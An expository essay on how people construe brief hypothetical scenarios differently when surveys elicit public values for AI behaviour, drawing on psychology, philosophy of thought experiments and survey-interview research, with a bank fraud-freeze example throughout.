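# Differences in how people read the brief hypotheticals used to elicit public values for AI

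## Short scenarios as a way to ask about values

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers who study it, often want to know how the public thinks an AI system should behave. A common method is to describe a situation in a few sentences and ask people for a verdict. Here is an invented example:

> A customer tells a bank's AI assistant to transfer money to another account. The assistant suspects fraud and freezes the transfer. Did it do the right thing?

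A text like this is a *vignette*, or brief hypothetical, a short written scenario that respondents judge. Most people could answer it in a few seconds, but it leaves out nearly everything a bank manager would ask about first. The manager would want to know how likely the fraud is, and whether this kind of alarm usually catches a thief or usually holds up somebody's rent. The manager would also ask whether the bank can reach the customer, whether that takes minutes or days, whether staff can lift the freeze, and whether the law lets a bank hold a customer's money at all.

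The answer to that last question changed in the United Kingdom on 30 October 2024. Banks there must normally credit the payee's account by the end of the next business day, but new rules let a bank hold certain payments for longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party (Regulatory Policy Committee, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). The bank must need the time to make enquiries with the customer or someone else relevant, and may delay no longer than necessary (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024, under the same title). The regulations cap the extra delay at 72 hours. Most respondents have probably never heard of these rules, and the vignette does not name a country.

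One respondent, Anna, pictures a retired man who is about to send his savings to a caller posing as a police officer. The assistant holds the money for an hour, an employee phones him, and he realises it is a scam, so Anna answers that the assistant acted rightly. Another, Ben, pictures a woman paying the deposit on a flat late on a Friday. The alarm went off only because the sum was large, and nobody at the bank picks up the phone until Monday, when the flat has already gone. Ben answers that the assistant acted wrongly. Both readings fit the text, and Anna and Ben may have no moral disagreement, since each might want the man's savings held and the woman's deposit sent.

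Agreement can mislead in the same way. Suppose Carla and David both answer yes. Carla thinks a bank should stop customers from ruining themselves, even against their wishes. David thinks customers should decide for themselves, but he imagines a freeze that the customer can cancel with one tap. A tally would show them agreeing, though they would disagree about what the bank should do if a customer insisted on going ahead.

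### Construals and values

A respondent's *construal* of a vignette is the situation they picture, including any facts the text does not give. *Construal variance* is the spread of construals among people who read the same text. It is small when nearly everyone pictures the same situation and large when the text allows readings as different as Anna's retired man and Ben's tenant.

Construal is different from what psychologists call "construal level", which is how concretely or abstractly a person represents something. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* gives the example of being environmentally friendly, which a person can represent concretely, as recycling or cycling to work, or abstractly, as making the world a better place. Anna and Ben both have a concrete picture, down to the day of the week, so their construal levels are about the same even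 though their construals are very different.

Respondents may not notice that they are missing information. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and asked whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The other groups read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments. Among readers of the full article, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among those who read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments for staying separate.

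People with half the facts rated their information as adequate as often as people with all of them, and they were somewhat more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Every group expected most other people to decide as they had. When some of the half-informed readers then saw the missing arguments, their overall support for merging moved to about the level of the fully informed group, although most individuals kept their first answer. The experimenters withheld the facts here, so the study provides little evidence about what readers invent to fill a gap. It does suggest that many readers would not notice the gap and so would not mention it in a survey.

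This matters because people's answers can shape how an AI system behaves. *Value elicitation* means asking people questions to learn what they consider right, wrong or important. *Value specification* means turning their answers into rules, rankings or training data for an AI system. Some projects do both. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used about 1,000 people's rankings of chatbot replies to derive changes to the company's public description of model behaviour. Suppose a bank did the same with the vignette above, found that 70% of respondents approved, and wrote the rule "freeze suspicious transfers". That rule would apply to both the retired man and the tenant, though the 70% may have had only the retired man in mind.

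### Four reasons for different answers

A survey that records a yes from one person and a no from another does not show why they differ. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different responses from whoever writes the rule.

The two respondents may hold different values. In that case, even when both are told about the retired man, the phone call and the one-hour delay, one still says that the bank has to protect him while the other says that he should be free to risk his own money. More detail will not resolve their disagreement, so somebody has to choose between their views, find a compromise, or let customers pick their own setting.

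They may have read the text differently, as Anna and Ben did. In that case a more specific rule could satisfy both, such as holding the payment if staff can reach the customer within the hour and otherwise sending it with a warning. *Situational judgment test validity* reports a study in which participants thought aloud while taking tests that ask people how they would respond to a described situation. When they felt that a scenario lacked detail, they made assumptions about who the people in it were, what tone they had used, how much was at stake, how urgent the matter was and whether the information was true. One participant spoke of "a fair amount of projection". The writers of such tests often leave details out on purpose, to spare the reader effort.

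The same worry has come up in research on morality. Sarkissian and colleagues asked participants about disagreements over a stabbing, in which some of the people disagreeing came from a very different culture or another species. *Folk Moral Objectivism* points out that the description of the stabbing left room for participants to suppose that the foreign or alien judge had in mind a ritual to which the victim had consented, or the punishment of a criminal. If so, the two judges were assessing different acts, and their apparent moral disagreement was something else. This is a conjecture about what participants thought, but the scenario gave them no reason to think otherwise.

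A third possibility is that the respondents differ in their beliefs about the world. Beliefs are easy to confuse with construals and can influence them. Someone who believes that most fraud alarms are false, for example, is more likely to picture a false one. But a construal is about this customer and this transfer, while a belief is about how things generally go. Two people can picture the same freeze and still disagree about whether freezes deter fraudsters or merely send them to another bank, a disagreement that evidence could in principle settle. *Decoding cultural conflicts* separates beliefs from values with the case of a company considering opening a daycare centre. In one version of the dispute, one person thinks the centre would help parents and the other thinks it would not. In the other version, both expect it to help parents and no one else, but only one of them finds that unfair.

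A vignette can try to remove differences of belief by stating the facts, but readers do not always accept or understand them. *Exploring what lies behind public preferences for avoiding health losses* reports a survey whose 1,030 respondents were told repeatedly that the health services they were comparing had the same costs and effects. Some respondents rejected this in the comment box, and others misread it.

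Finally, a person may be inconsistent, and Ben might have said yes on another day. In interviews about whether researchers may link people's records without asking them, *The acceptability of conducting data linkage research without obtaining consent* found that many participants changed sides several times within a single scenario as they thought aloud, weighing privacy against public benefit. Such a person has values, probably two that conflict, and a single recorded answer shows only the one that prevailed at the time. In the daycare example, too, two people who both believe that the centre helps parents and leaves others out can give opposite answers if the framing of the question draws one to the first thought and the other to the second.

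It is hard to say how often each of these occurs, and the best figures come from a related task. Developers train chatbots partly on the judgements of *annotators*, people who compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one large collection of such comparisons and 24% in another. They read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. In about a fifth (20% and 22%), the request was underspecified and each reply answered a different, reasonable reading of it. For instance, one user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a type of database software. In one reply, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed the server's command prompt and waited. An annotator's choice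 between these depends on what they think the user wanted.

Many more of the disputes were about taste, especially how long a reply should be. Mistakes in the replies played a part in 14% of disputed pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. These numbers don't transfer directly to moral vignettes, where length and layout hardly matter and missing facts matter a great deal. Sorting disputes by cause is also difficult. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same 50 examples from each collection, their agreement on the causes was 0.59 and 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They could see the full request and both replies, which is much more information than a pollster gets from yes-or-no answers.

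Differences in how people read a scenario may not cancel out in a large sample, because they may not be random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, notes that ambiguous language can lead people with different identities to systematically different interpretations of the same text. Older respondents, for example, might be quicker to picture the retired man, and younger ones the tenant. A pollster would then report that the generations disagree about how far banks should protect their customers, when they differ mainly in which customer they pictured.

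### Why researchers use vignettes

Researchers use short scenarios, despite how much they leave open, mainly because the obvious alternative, asking about principles in the abstract, is worse. Nearly everyone will presumably say yes if asked whether an AI should protect customers from fraud, and yes again if asked whether it should respect customers' decisions about their own money. Those answers don't show what people want when the two principles conflict, so a vignette describes a case where they do. Alexander and Becker (1978), in *The Use of Vignettes in Survey Research*, argued that concrete descriptions give more valid and reliable measures of opinion than the abstract questions usual in surveys, and illustrated the method with a study of how police officers and nurses react to crime victims. By their definition, which *The link between corporate sustainability and willingness to invest*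 quotes as the classic one, vignettes "contain precise references to what are thought to be the most important factors" in a judgement. The researcher chooses those factors, so a respondent may have to guess at another factor that they consider more important.

Vignettes also let large numbers of people take part "without undue expense", as *Decision making preferences in the medical encounter* puts it. They can describe situations that it would be wrong to create, such as a bank freezing the savings of a random half of its customers to study their reactions. *Development of GROVE*, a reporting guideline for vignette experiments in health care, makes the same case for studies of doctors and patients, where manipulating real consultations is often impractical or unethical.

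Short scenarios are also easy to vary. In a *factorial survey*, researchers write many versions of one story, systematically changing a few details, and compare the answers to see which details affect them. In *Vignette Analysis*, Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022) attribute the use of vignettes in surveys to a wish to bring social context into measurement. For the journal issue that Verneuer-Emre and colleagues edited, Edgar Treischl and Tobias Wolbring reviewed 441 publications that used factorial surveys. One of their examples describes Mr Müller, a heavy smoker who goes to a top-class restaurant for a beer and lights up although smoking is prohibited and nobody else there smokes. Other versions change the details about him or the restaurant. Factorial surveys often ask about right and wrong. Of the 106 articles in an earlier review, cited in *Psychological, situational and application-related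 determinants of the intention to self-test*, 62 measured normative judgements.

Of the advantages of vignettes, comparability is the most threatened by differences in interpretation. *Measuring young adolescent perceptions of relationships* says that vignettes make answers comparable by setting the same context for every participant, but leave more room for interpretation than ordinary survey questions. The more room the shared wording leaves, the less certain it is that everyone is judging the same case. *Presentation Format Differences in Factorial Surveys* also raises doubts about realism. It reports systematic differences between vignette answers and real-life measures of attitudes and behaviour, and leaves open whether factorial surveys improve measurement at all. Alexander and Becker's claim may still hold, since a vignette can fall short of real life and still work better than an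 abstract question.

Vignettes have three uses that bear on AI. Academic surveys use them to measure what people consider acceptable. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) found that a few perceived moral qualities, such as dishonesty and unnaturalness, are good predictors of which uses of AI people accept. Crowd-sourcing projects use vignettes to collect moral judgements as data for AI systems. Examples include the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes, and *Morality is Contextual* (2025), whose 60 scenarios about killing, lawbreaking and deception draw on dilemmas in which the right answer depends heavily on context. Citizens' panels, whose members hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations, use scenarios to give members something specific to discuss.

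*A decade of public engagement regarding human germline gene editing* found that nearly half of the projects it reviewed concentrated on how far people accepted or supported particular uses of editing the genes of human embryos, sperm or eggs. Answers to such questions do not reveal the values behind them. The questions also leave the uses open to interpretation, so participants who approve of editing to prevent "severe" genetic disease may each have a different disease in mind.

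## Why readers fill in a story differently

### A different object of judgement

In experiments from the 1940s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students what they thought of politicians. He told some that their peers had a low opinion of politicians and others that their peers had a high one, and the students' own opinions moved the same way. Asch thought this was because the two groups were judging different people, not because they went along with the crowd. According to Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), students who heard the low opinion took "politicians" to mean people like the corrupt officials of Tammany Hall, the political machine that once dominated New York City. Those who heard the high opinion thought of statesmen such as Franklin D. Roosevelt. Both groups might have said the same about Roosevelt if Asch had asked about him by name.

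On this explanation, Anna and Ben disagreed about the frozen bank transfer because Anna pictured a retired man and Ben pictured a tenant, much as one of Asch's groups thought of Roosevelt and the other of Tammany Hall. But Asch's students may have adopted their peers' opinion first and thought of suitable politicians afterwards. Ben may likewise have disliked the freeze from the start and pictured a tenant to justify himself.

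*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) offers evidence that how people interpret a question affects how they answer it. It studied the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. For example, people who would rather spend an evening at a concert than at the cinema usually give a higher estimate of how many others would choose the concert than people who prefer the cinema do. The effect was larger when a question left more room for interpretation, and larger for a general version of a question than for a specific version of it. People who chose differently had also interpreted the options differently, in ways that fitted their choices. They could have formed those interpretations before or after choosing. But when the experimenter led people to interpret the options in the same way, they tended to choose the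 same option, which would be odd if interpretations were only excuses for choices already made. The experiments tested choices between options, so the result applies to moral verdicts by analogy.

The false consensus effect also suggests that people don't realise how much their answer depends on their own reading. Dale Griffin and Lee Ross made this argument in a 1991 review, and Ross restated it with other colleagues in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995), which separates two claims. The first, which psychologists had accepted for decades, is that people respond to a situation as they interpret it. The second, less familiar claim is that people take their own interpretation for the plain facts, and so make too little allowance for other interpretations when they explain or predict what someone else does. Ross and his colleagues call this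 *naive realism*. If Anna is a naive realist, she will take Ben's answer to be about the retired man she imagined, and conclude that Ben does not care whether old people lose their savings.

Griffin, Dunning and Ross (1990) had tested a version of the second claim by asking people to predict behaviour in briefly described situations and to say how far off they might be. People with no assurance that they had pictured the details correctly were about as confident as people told to assume they had. People became less confident only when the experimenters made them think of other ways the situation might have looked. Survey respondents reading a vignette usually get no such prompt.

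Naive realism doesn't always lead people to overlook differences in construal. Robinson and his colleagues recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students from campus groups and gave them six vignettes, each about one woman's decision to have an abortion. In one she had been raped, and in another the pregnancy threatened her career. The students rated their sympathy for each woman and how typical her case was, then guessed how the two sides would answer. Pro-choice students felt more sympathy by an average of 2.0 points, but they guessed the gap was 3.3 points and pro-life students guessed 3.7. The two sides also overestimated how much they differed about which cases were typical, and their actual ratings of typicality showed no reliable difference.

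So people seem to overlook differences in how others interpret a situation in some settings and exaggerate them in others, particularly when they know they are dealing with an opposing camp. In a second study, about a racially charged attack in New York, even students in neither camp overestimated how far apart liberals and conservatives were. A pollster who finds that two political parties disagree about the bank's freeze could make the same mistake by assuming that their supporters picture very different customers.

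### What the writer must have meant

The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation partly explains why a reader supplies one missing fact and not another. Grice argued that listeners normally assume a speaker is cooperating with them. They expect the speaker to say as much as they need and no more, to have grounds for it, to keep to the point and to be clear. When a remark taken literally would fall short of this, they work out what the speaker must have meant. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say the garage is open, but the driver infers that it is because the remark would otherwise be useless.

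People who read a survey can treat its author in the same way. One reader of the bank vignette may reason that the author would probably not have mentioned the assistant's suspicion if it were baseless, so fraud is likely. Another may reason that nobody asks "Did it do the right thing?" about a decision that turned out well, so the customer was probably honest. A third may notice that the text doesn't mention a phone call and conclude that the bank couldn't reach the customer. These are all sensible guesses about what the author meant, but the author may not have considered any of these points.

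Psychologists have used Grice's ideas to reconsider some well-known apparent errors of reasoning. In a task by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. However, a reader who expects the options to be mutually exclusive may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, which would make the popular answer reasonable. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, applied Grice's principles to four tasks of this type and analysed what participants had consciously taken them to mean. They describe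 working out what a speaker means as a judgement under uncertainty. If so, we should expect even careful readers to vary somewhat in their answers, because people who weigh the same clues can still reach different conclusions.

Inference of this sort also leads readers to agree on many details. Almost everyone will assume that the customer in the vignette owns the account, that the money is real and that the assistant is technically able to freeze a payment. The vignette leaves these details out because they are obvious. Problems arise when readers can naturally fill a gap in several ways and their choice changes the verdict.

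Grice's account suggests that adding details one at a time may not fix the problem. If a new version of the vignette mentions that the customer is 78, readers will suppose that her age matters and may think a scam is more likely. The two versions then lack *information equivalence*, the condition that changing one detail leaves readers' beliefs about everything else unchanged.

### Thought experiments as small fictions

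Philosophers also have reason to worry about missing facts, because they often test a theory by asking what people would say about an invented case, a practice they call the *method of cases*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* includes a supplement on the method's logical structure, which covers what exactly a person accepts when they judge a hypothetical case.

In a well-known example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Most philosophers would say that this person has a true belief about the time but does not know what time it is. But the description allows that the person had just heard a church bell strike the hour, in which case they do know. So the usual verdict is false in some situations that fit the description. Readers leave out the bell, generally without noticing that there was anything to decide.

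Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis (2009) proposed that readers treat such a case as a very short piece of fiction. More is true in a story than its author writes down. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that Sherlock Holmes does not have a third nostril, although the author never says so. Lewis suggested, roughly, that readers should imagine someone telling the story as known fact, in a world that differs from ours only as much as the story requires. In another version of his proposal, they start from the world as the author's community believed it to be. In both versions, a story about a stopped clock contains no bell unless the author includes one.

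This works well for Holmes's nostrils, since everyone has the same background to draw on. It gives less guidance about the bank, because most readers don't know whether a typical fraud alarm is right or wrong and have to rely on what they have heard or lived through. Someone whose father lost his savings to a phone scammer and someone whose wages a bank once held for a week may both follow Lewis's instructions and end up with different stories.

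Ernest Sosa, a philosopher of knowledge, used a similar thought to defend philosophy against surveys. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students from different cultural backgrounds judged a story about knowledge differently. In the story, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He is unaware that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three quarters of the Western students said that Bob only believes Jill drives an American car, while a small majority of the East Asian students said that he really knows it. Weinberg and his colleagues saw such differences as a threat to the whole practice of relying on intuitions.

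Sosa replied in two papers, *Experimental philosophy and philosophical intuition* (2007) and *A defense of the use of intuitions in philosophy* (2009), that a survey records people's responses to words, and that opposite responses need not be a real disagreement. Respondents may understand a key word such as "knows" differently. They may also bring different assumptions to the story, as readers of fiction do, especially if they come from different cultures. For example, one student might picture Jill as someone who has always insisted on buying American, and Bob as an old friend who is aware of this. This Bob has a good reason for his belief that does not depend on the Buick, so perhaps he does know. Another student might picture a Jill who buys whatever is cheapest. The two students give opposite answers, but each could accept the other's answer about the Jill the other had pictured.

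Later researchers, including Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan in 2015, repeated the Buick survey and did not find a cultural difference, so the case is a poor example of one. But Sosa's point doesn't depend on that case, and it applies to any survey that reports a disagreement over a short story.

The main reply to Sosa is that his explanation shows only that two people might have judged different cases, not that they did. If the possibility were enough, no survey could count as evidence of moral disagreement, because no text is complete. A researcher can test Sosa's explanation in a particular case by writing the disputed fact into the story. For example, the text could say that Jill has no loyalty to American cars and that Bob knows this. If respondents now agree, Sosa was probably right about them. If they are as divided as before, something else must explain it, perhaps another gap in the story,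 different understandings of "knows", or a real disagreement.

Some disagreements survive this treatment. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Philosophers have argued about this and related cases for decades, and one reason they write such strange stories is to rule out ways of avoiding the choice, for instance by saying that the man's body will certainly stop the trolley. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% thought one should not push him and 22% thought one should. A few may have pictured a trolley that might not stop. But specialists have had plenty of opportunity to notice when they are talking about different cases, so it is hard to believe that this explains the whole split.

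Robinson and his colleagues' abortion vignettes provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Pro-choice and pro-life students largely agreed on which of the six cases were typical, but differed in how much sympathy they felt. They may have pictured the individual women differently, which the typicality ratings would not show.

### Distance and abstraction

Construal-level theory seems to predict how a reader's mental picture will affect the verdict. According to the theory, people think about an event more abstractly when it is far off in time or space, involves strangers, or is hypothetical. Construal level is not the same thing as construal, but an abstract picture may leave out details that would excuse somebody.

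Tal Eyal and colleagues (2008) tested this with stories such as one about a brother and sister who have sex once, using contraception, and keep it secret. The researchers expected people who imagined the event a year from now to think of it simply as incest, and people who imagined it tomorrow to give more weight to the precautions. Their Israeli participants did judge the distant acts more harshly.

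Gong and Medin (2012) found the reverse at an American university. They had some students explain *why* they would look after their health, to make them think abstractly, and others explain *how*, to make them think concretely. The concrete group then judged the same kinds of acts more harshly. Gong and Medin also got the opposite of Eyal's result in an experiment with Eyal's own materials, which set the acts either tomorrow or next year. These studies were small, with 32 to 46 participants each. When Eyal tried two of Gong and Medin's experiments in Israel, the results were inconclusive.

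Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić (2014) ran four larger replications. Distance in time had no systematic effect. Social distance made judgements harsher, as Eyal and colleagues had found, while directly inducing abstract thinking made them milder, as Gong and Medin had found. So it would be unwise to assume people are harsher or more lenient about an AI system merely because the scenario is hypothetical or set in the future.

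### Values and construals in one formula

A simple model shows what a divided survey can and can't reveal. Let Y be a respondent's answer to the bank vignette, 1 if they approve of the freeze and 0 if they disapprove. Y depends on the respondent's values and on their construal of the vignette, C. Suppose that construals differ only in the probability people assign to the transfer being fraudulent, and that values differ only in how high this probability must be before people approve.

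The variance of Y measures how divided the sample is. If a share *p* of respondents approve, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. A standard result called the law of total variance divides it into two parts:

> Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|C)] + Var(E[Y|C])

Here E means an average and the vertical bar means "given". The *within-construal* part, E[Var(Y|C)], measures how divided people are when they picture the same probability of fraud, averaged over all the probabilities that people picture. The *between-construal* part, Var(E[Y|C]), measures how much the approval rate varies between groups of people who picture different probabilities. The within-construal part may not correspond to disagreement about values, and the between-construal part may not correspond to the effect of reading the text differently.

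People with the same values sometimes disagree about a hypothetical only because they fill in its details differently. Suppose that everybody approves of the freeze if fraud is at least 80% likely and disapproves otherwise. Half of the respondents picture a probability of 95% and approve, and the other half picture 50% and disapprove. Respondents within each half agree, so the within-construal part of the variance is 0. The approval rates of the two halves are 1 and 0, so the between-construal part is 0.25, which is all of the variance and the maximum possible for a yes-or-no question.

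Suppose a sample has two groups of equal size. Group A needs a 90% probability of fraud to approve, and assumes it is 95%. Group B needs 40% and assumes 50%. Everyone approves, so the variance and both of its parts are 0, and a pollster would report a consensus. Now suppose someone adds to the vignette that such alarms are right 60% of the time, and all respondents accept this. Group A now disapproves and Group B still approves, so the sample splits evenly. The variance rises to 0.25, all of it within-construal because everyone now has the same construal. The groups already disagreed about values before the sentence was added, but their different construals hid it.

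When people's values influence what they picture, the between-construal part can include disagreement about values. Suppose one group cares most about customers' freedom and requires a 90% probability of fraud before approving. Its members tend to think of false alarms, so they picture 50% and disapprove. A more protective group requires only 40% and thinks of scams, so its members picture 95% and approve. People who share a construal all give the same answer, so the formula puts the entire 0.25 in the between-construal part, as it did for the sample in which everyone required 80%. Yet these two groups have very different values, and they would still split evenly if both pictured 60%.

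The formula's arithmetic is right here, but its between-construal part does not measure what construals *cause*. The approval rate among people who picture 50% is 0 because all of them belong to the freedom-minded group. If everybody pictured 50%, the rate would be one half. The two figures match only when construals are unrelated to values and to anything else that affects the answer, and there is reason to doubt that they usually are. In Cohen's experiments, learning which party backed a welfare policy changed what people assumed the policy would do. Asking respondents what they pictured and putting their replies into the formula would not solve this, even if they answered honestly. Outside this simplified model, the within-construal part also includes people's inconsistency and their differing beliefs about the world, so it isn't a pure measure of values either.

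Random assignment can separate values from construals. A researcher writes several versions of the vignette, each with a different probability of fraud, and randomly assigns one to each respondent. The probability is a *stipulated fact*, which respondents are asked to take as true. Because assignment is random, freedom-minded and protective people are equally likely to read each version. If approval differs between versions by more than sampling error, the stipulated figure caused the difference. The figure cannot explain disagreement among people who read the same version.

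The table gives the share of each sample that would approve.

| Sample | No figure given | Told 60% | Told 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone requires 80%; half picture 95%, half 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Half require 90% and picture 95%; half require 40% and picture 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Half require 90% and picture 50%; half require 40% and picture 95% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When the vignette gives no figure, the top and bottom samples look identical, and the middle one looks unanimous. When it states the probability, the middle and bottom samples give the same answers because they hold the same values. The formula also works better with the stated figure in place of C. Suppose half of each sample reads 60% and the other half reads 95%. In the top sample, all of the variance (0.25) lies between the two versions. In the bottom sample, 0.125 lies within versions and 0.0625 between them,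 so two thirds of the variance now shows up as disagreement among people who were told the same thing.

The bank could satisfy everyone in the top sample by freezing any transfer that is at least 80% likely to be fraudulent. No probability threshold would satisfy everyone in the bottom sample, because its two halves disagree about every transfer with a probability of fraud from 40% up to 90%.

This depends on respondents picturing 60% when they read "60%", and on the figure not changing what they assume about the customer or the length of the delay. The result also depends on which figures the researcher chooses. If the versions said 92% and 95%, all three samples would approve unanimously, and the researcher would learn nothing about how they differ. It would make more sense to use probabilities that the bank's alarms actually produce, since the rule will apply to those cases.

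## What survey interviews show about misread questions

Nobody can count how many people misread the vignette about the bank, because its author never decided how likely the fraud was or how long the freeze lasted. Misreadings are easier to count in government surveys. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks whether a household has bought furniture, it uses a written definition of furniture, so researchers can check the answer against it. In the 1990s the psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad began using such definitions to measure how often people misread everyday questions and whether talking to the interviewer helps.

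### Floor lamps and half bathrooms

*How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes Conrad and Schober's first experiment. About 40 people sat in a laboratory with floor plans, job descriptions, receipts and other papers about invented characters. Professional interviewers from the Census Bureau, who could not see the papers, telephoned them and asked 12 questions from current government surveys.

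Half of the time, the papers fitted the question in an obvious way. Someone asked whether a character had bought household furniture might find a receipt for an end table. The other half of the time, the fit was awkward. The receipt might be for a floor lamp, and the correct answer would be no because the official definition of furniture excludes lamps. Under the official definitions, a character who babysits for several families has only one job, and a room with only a toilet is not a "half bathroom", which needs two fixtures.

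Half of the interviewers used *standardised interviewing*, in which they read each question exactly as written and left the respondent to interpret it. If a respondent asked what a word meant, the interviewer could repeat the question or ask for the respondent's own interpretation, but could not explain. Supporters of this method argue that an interviewer who explains may also mislead, and that answers are comparable only if everyone hears the same words. The other interviewers used *conversational interviewing*, in which they read out the same questions but could then explain them in any way they liked, whether a respondent asked for help or the interviewer suspected a misunderstanding.

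In the obvious cases, 97% of answers were correct with standardised interviewing and 98% with conversational interviewing. In the awkward cases, the figures were 28% and 87%. But the median conversational interview took 11.5 minutes, compared with 3.4 for a standardised one, and some of the extra time was spent on cases that needed no discussion.

Schober, Conrad and Fricker's *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?* reports tests of three cheaper compromises with the same questions and papers. The table compares these with the two original methods, using accuracy figures from Conrad and Schober's later review, *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*.

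| What the interviewer may do | Correct answers in awkward cases | Median length (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain nothing | 28% | 3.4 |
| Read out the definition if asked | 59% | 7.8 |
| Explain in their own words if asked | 55% | 7.4 |
| Read out the definition, asked or not | 66% | 7.6 |
| Explain in their own words, asked or not | 87% | 11.5 |

The three compromises did not differ reliably from one another, but all of them beat explaining nothing and fell short of full conversation.

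Respondents were poor judges of when they needed help. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, analysed transcripts from all five groups. Where help was available, people asked for it in 47% of the awkward cases and 16% of the obvious ones, so they had some sense of which cases were awkward but didn't ask for help in about half of them. What the interviewer explained also mattered. When interviewers gave only parts of a definition that were irrelevant to the case, 33% of answers were correct, hardly more than with no explanation.

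Real interviewers don't always standardise strictly and sometimes use their common sense, so Schober and colleagues asked 11 Census Bureau interviewers to work as they normally did. These interviewers departed from the script on about a fifth of the questions, and their respondents answered only 36% of the awkward cases correctly. In the awkward cases where the interviewer departed from the script, 79% of answers were correct. The study had only 21 respondents, but it suggests that ordinary practice was much closer to strict standardisation than to conversation.

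### Misreadings about people's own lives

The experimenters made half the cases awkward on purpose, so their results don't show how often such cases come up in practice. To find out, Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, recruited 227 people from a national sample. Interviewers asked them the same ten questions about their own homes and purchases twice, about a week apart. The first interview was always standardised. The second was standardised for about half the respondents, chosen at random, and conversational for the rest.

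When both interviews were standardised, 11.0% of answers changed, probably because of ordinary slips of memory and reporting, compared with 21.8% when the second interview was conversational. One respondent first said five people lived in the house, counting a sister who was away at college. A week later, another interviewer explained that students living away don't count, and the respondent changed the answer to four.

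To check whether the changed answers were more accurate, interviewers also asked people who reported a purchase to list what they had bought. In the standardised interviews, 57% of the listed items fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% in the conversational interviews. The conversational interviews took 9 minutes rather than 5, a much smaller increase than in the laboratory.

In a transcribed sample of the conversational interviews, these respondents asked what a question meant on only 6 of 165 occasions, although the interviewers had encouraged them to ask if they had the slightest doubt. They usually didn't sound confused either. Interviewers often explained a term immediately after reading out the question, guessing where people might go wrong. About three quarters of these departures from the script left the answer unchanged.

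Conrad and Schober suggest that a few extra words could have prevented most of the misunderstandings about moving expenses. Nearly all of these came from people who counted their own travel costs or the cost of moving without professional help, for example by renting a truck. Misunderstandings about furniture were harder to prevent because they involved 23 of the 26 parts of the definition, and a question that dealt with all of them would be very long. Similarly, a short phrase can clarify a vignette when most readers fill a gap in one of two ways, but a gap that they fill in twenty ways may need a page of explanation.

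Critics of conversational interviewing worry that interviewers will give wrong explanations, or that each will push respondents toward different answers. In the telephone study, interviewers explained definitions on 121 questions and did so accurately on 116. West, Conrad and colleagues tested the second worry in a national face-to-face survey, reported in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (2018). Conversational interviewing improved the answers without substantially increasing how much they depended on the individual interviewer.

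Explanations can still fail to correct a misreading. In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, Schober and colleagues (2018) studied 131 interviews about tobacco use. They asked what respondents had taken expressions such as "smoking" and "every day" to mean, then gave them the questionnaire again with standard definitions. The second time, 12% changed their answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their lives. During the original interviews, interviewers sometimes gave no explanation when one was needed. Some of the explanations they did give didn't help, and some seemed to make understanding worse.

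Other misreadings in the study did not change the answer. Someone who has smoked a packet a day for twenty years has passed 100 cigarettes by any definition. Likewise, a reader of the bank vignette who thinks customers should always decide for themselves will disapprove of the freeze whether they picture a scam or a false alarm. How people read the vignette matters most when their verdict depends on which of the two they picture.

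### Explanations from a computer

Conversational interviewing is expensive partly because it takes up an interviewer's time. Software can offer definitions more cheaply, but people have to request them. In one of the laboratory studies that Conrad and Schober review, respondents answered the same government questions on a computer and could click for a definition. Those told to request definitions to be sure they understood did so in 83% of awkward cases, compared with 23% for those told only that definitions were available. *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys* (Conrad, Couper and colleagues, 2006) reports two further experiments in which people rarely requested definitions, but did so more often for technical terms and when one click was enough. People would presumably request few definitions for a vignette written in everyday language.

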